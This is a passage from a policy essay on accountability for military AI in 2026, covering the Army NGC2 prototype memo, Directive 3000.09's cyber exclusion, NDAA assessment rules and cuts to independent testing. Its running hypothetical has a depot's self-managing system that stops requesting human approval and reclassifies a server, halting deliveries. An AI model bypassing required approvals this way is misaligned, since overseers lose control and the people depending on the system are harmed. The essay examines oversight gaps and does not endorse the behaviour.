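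On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote in a signed memo that it had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could neither see what users were doing nor verify that the software was secure (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Chiulli advised treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect (*Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*).

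Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, called the memo part of the process for sorting out such problems. He said the team had fixed most of them within days or weeks, though one application still needed work, according to *Army memo calls NGC2 prototype very high risk* on the news aggregator Particle News.

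These replies do not contradict the memo. Early prototypes often have serious flaws, and Chiulli's job was to find them before soldiers depended on the system. Palantir's statement covers less than the memo, because Chiulli also assessed other companies' applications and the Army's control over access.

The missing records are harder to repair. Particle News lists a lack of activity logging among the findings. Adding logging shows officials what happens from that day on, but not what users or intruders did before. If the depot's server had kept no log, investigators could not have established that the system stopped requesting approval in August, and would have known only that deliveries stopped while the watch officer was on duty.

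The Army went ahead with the system and in June 2026 chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, the first major contract after the prototype, Breaking Defense reported. That summer its leaders called the system "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. This is the buyer's own verdict, so it is weaker evidence that the flaws are gone than an independent test would be. The prototype was also mainly for sharing information. An official authorising a self-managing system would need to see what the software does as well as what its users do.

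### The rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military autonomy, would not help the battalion. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a Pentagon official pointed to other policies and said the original 2012 directive had also excluded cyber systems.

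In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late 2026, so the exclusion probably still stands. In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that the directive should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. That change would still leave out the depot's server, which has nothing to do with weapons.

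Trump's memorandum contains a rule that could apply to the server. Agencies must ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that secretly changed how the depot's system learns would break this rule. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a system that modifies itself using a learning method the government has already accepted. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, so it does not settle who answers for an outage.

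The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, fit the case better. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand the technology and how to use it, and that its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. At the depot, an administrator should therefore be able to find out when the system classified the server as "routine" and which approvals led to that classification.

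The principles were still in force in late 2026, but more as a standard for future rules than as a test that every system had to pass. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to include them in a common framework for assessing AI models. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the framework is due in June 2027 and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. They also quote Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, in which he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

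The act counts an AI system as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A self-managing system may have only eight users, the administrators who run it, even though thousands of people depend on the servers it changes. Unless the Pentagon counts those thousands as users too, it could leave some of its most consequential systems out of the assessments.

A newer instruction assigns responsibility more clearly. Since 8 September 2026, developers have been fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction covers scripts as well as programs, so it might apply to an AI agent that writes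 its own repair for a live server. But if the agent writes a script with nobody present, the force still has to decide who counts as the developer.

Congress was considering stricter rules for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have human supervision, a way for people to intervene, and records of how the systems select targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to the committee's contents list. Incident reports would probably be more useful in the depot's case than the rules on weapons, because another depot with the same warehouse program could learn of the fault before its own deliveries stopped.

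Neither draft had become law by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Both drafts also contain right-to-repair provisions, which might let the depot's own staff correct a faulty patch. Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House committee, doubted that major reforms of this kind would survive the negotiations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

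### Who checks before the people go

Some responsibility for the depot's failure may lie with whoever cut its staff. Section 129a of Title 10 of the US Code requires an analysis before the defence secretary cuts planned civilian staffing. The analysis must cover workload, force structure, lethality, readiness, operational effectiveness, stress on the military force and full cost. An honest analysis of the depot's workload would have had to consider who would do the software's work when it failed.

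This requirement covers only civilian posts, so a force that replaces uniformed administrators or contractors with software does not have to do the same analysis. The law also does not require the analysis to reach a particular conclusion. Without departmental guidance on how to do the analysis, an official could formally comply with a very thin study.

Independent testers are another check. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that someone outside a weapons programme would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 and told it to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

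The cut is defensible because the armed services run their own tests, and a second layer of testers can repeat their work and delay equipment that troops need. Opponents, including Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that the military would lose independent oversight. The services want their programmes to succeed, so they have a motive to test gently or accept a poor result. The F-35's logistics software is evidence for the opponents' view, because Pentagon testers helped show how much manual work it needed. The saving also appears in the budget at once, while a missed fault may cost nothing until a system is in use.

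Further cuts may follow. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. Yet the Senate draft would expand the office's job to include ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It could hardly do that job well with a third of the money. Congress has given some protection to certain related teams, which attack the Pentagon's own systems to test them. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the secretary from eliminating these teams unless he first sends Congress a certification.

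### Britain and NATO

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing separate security accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design, under which the senior official in charge of a programme answers for its cyber risk throughout the programme's life. At a British depot, that official would have much of the responsibility that the American system divides between the programme manager and the authorising official.

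The battalion would have less trouble finding out whom to ask. But an official trying to deliver a system on time has a reason to play down its weaknesses. Chiulli did not run the Army's prototype programme, which probably made it easier to write such a blunt memo about it.

The ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI also cover more systems than Directive 3000.09 does, because they apply to AI throughout defence and not only in weapons. A learning system that patches a supply server would therefore come under them. The rules require the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

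NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021, including accountability and traceability, but each country applies them through its own law and chain of command. If the depot served a NATO force, the commander, the watch officer and the authorising official might work for three governments. An investigator from one country might have no power to question the other two countries' officials or see the supplier's contract.
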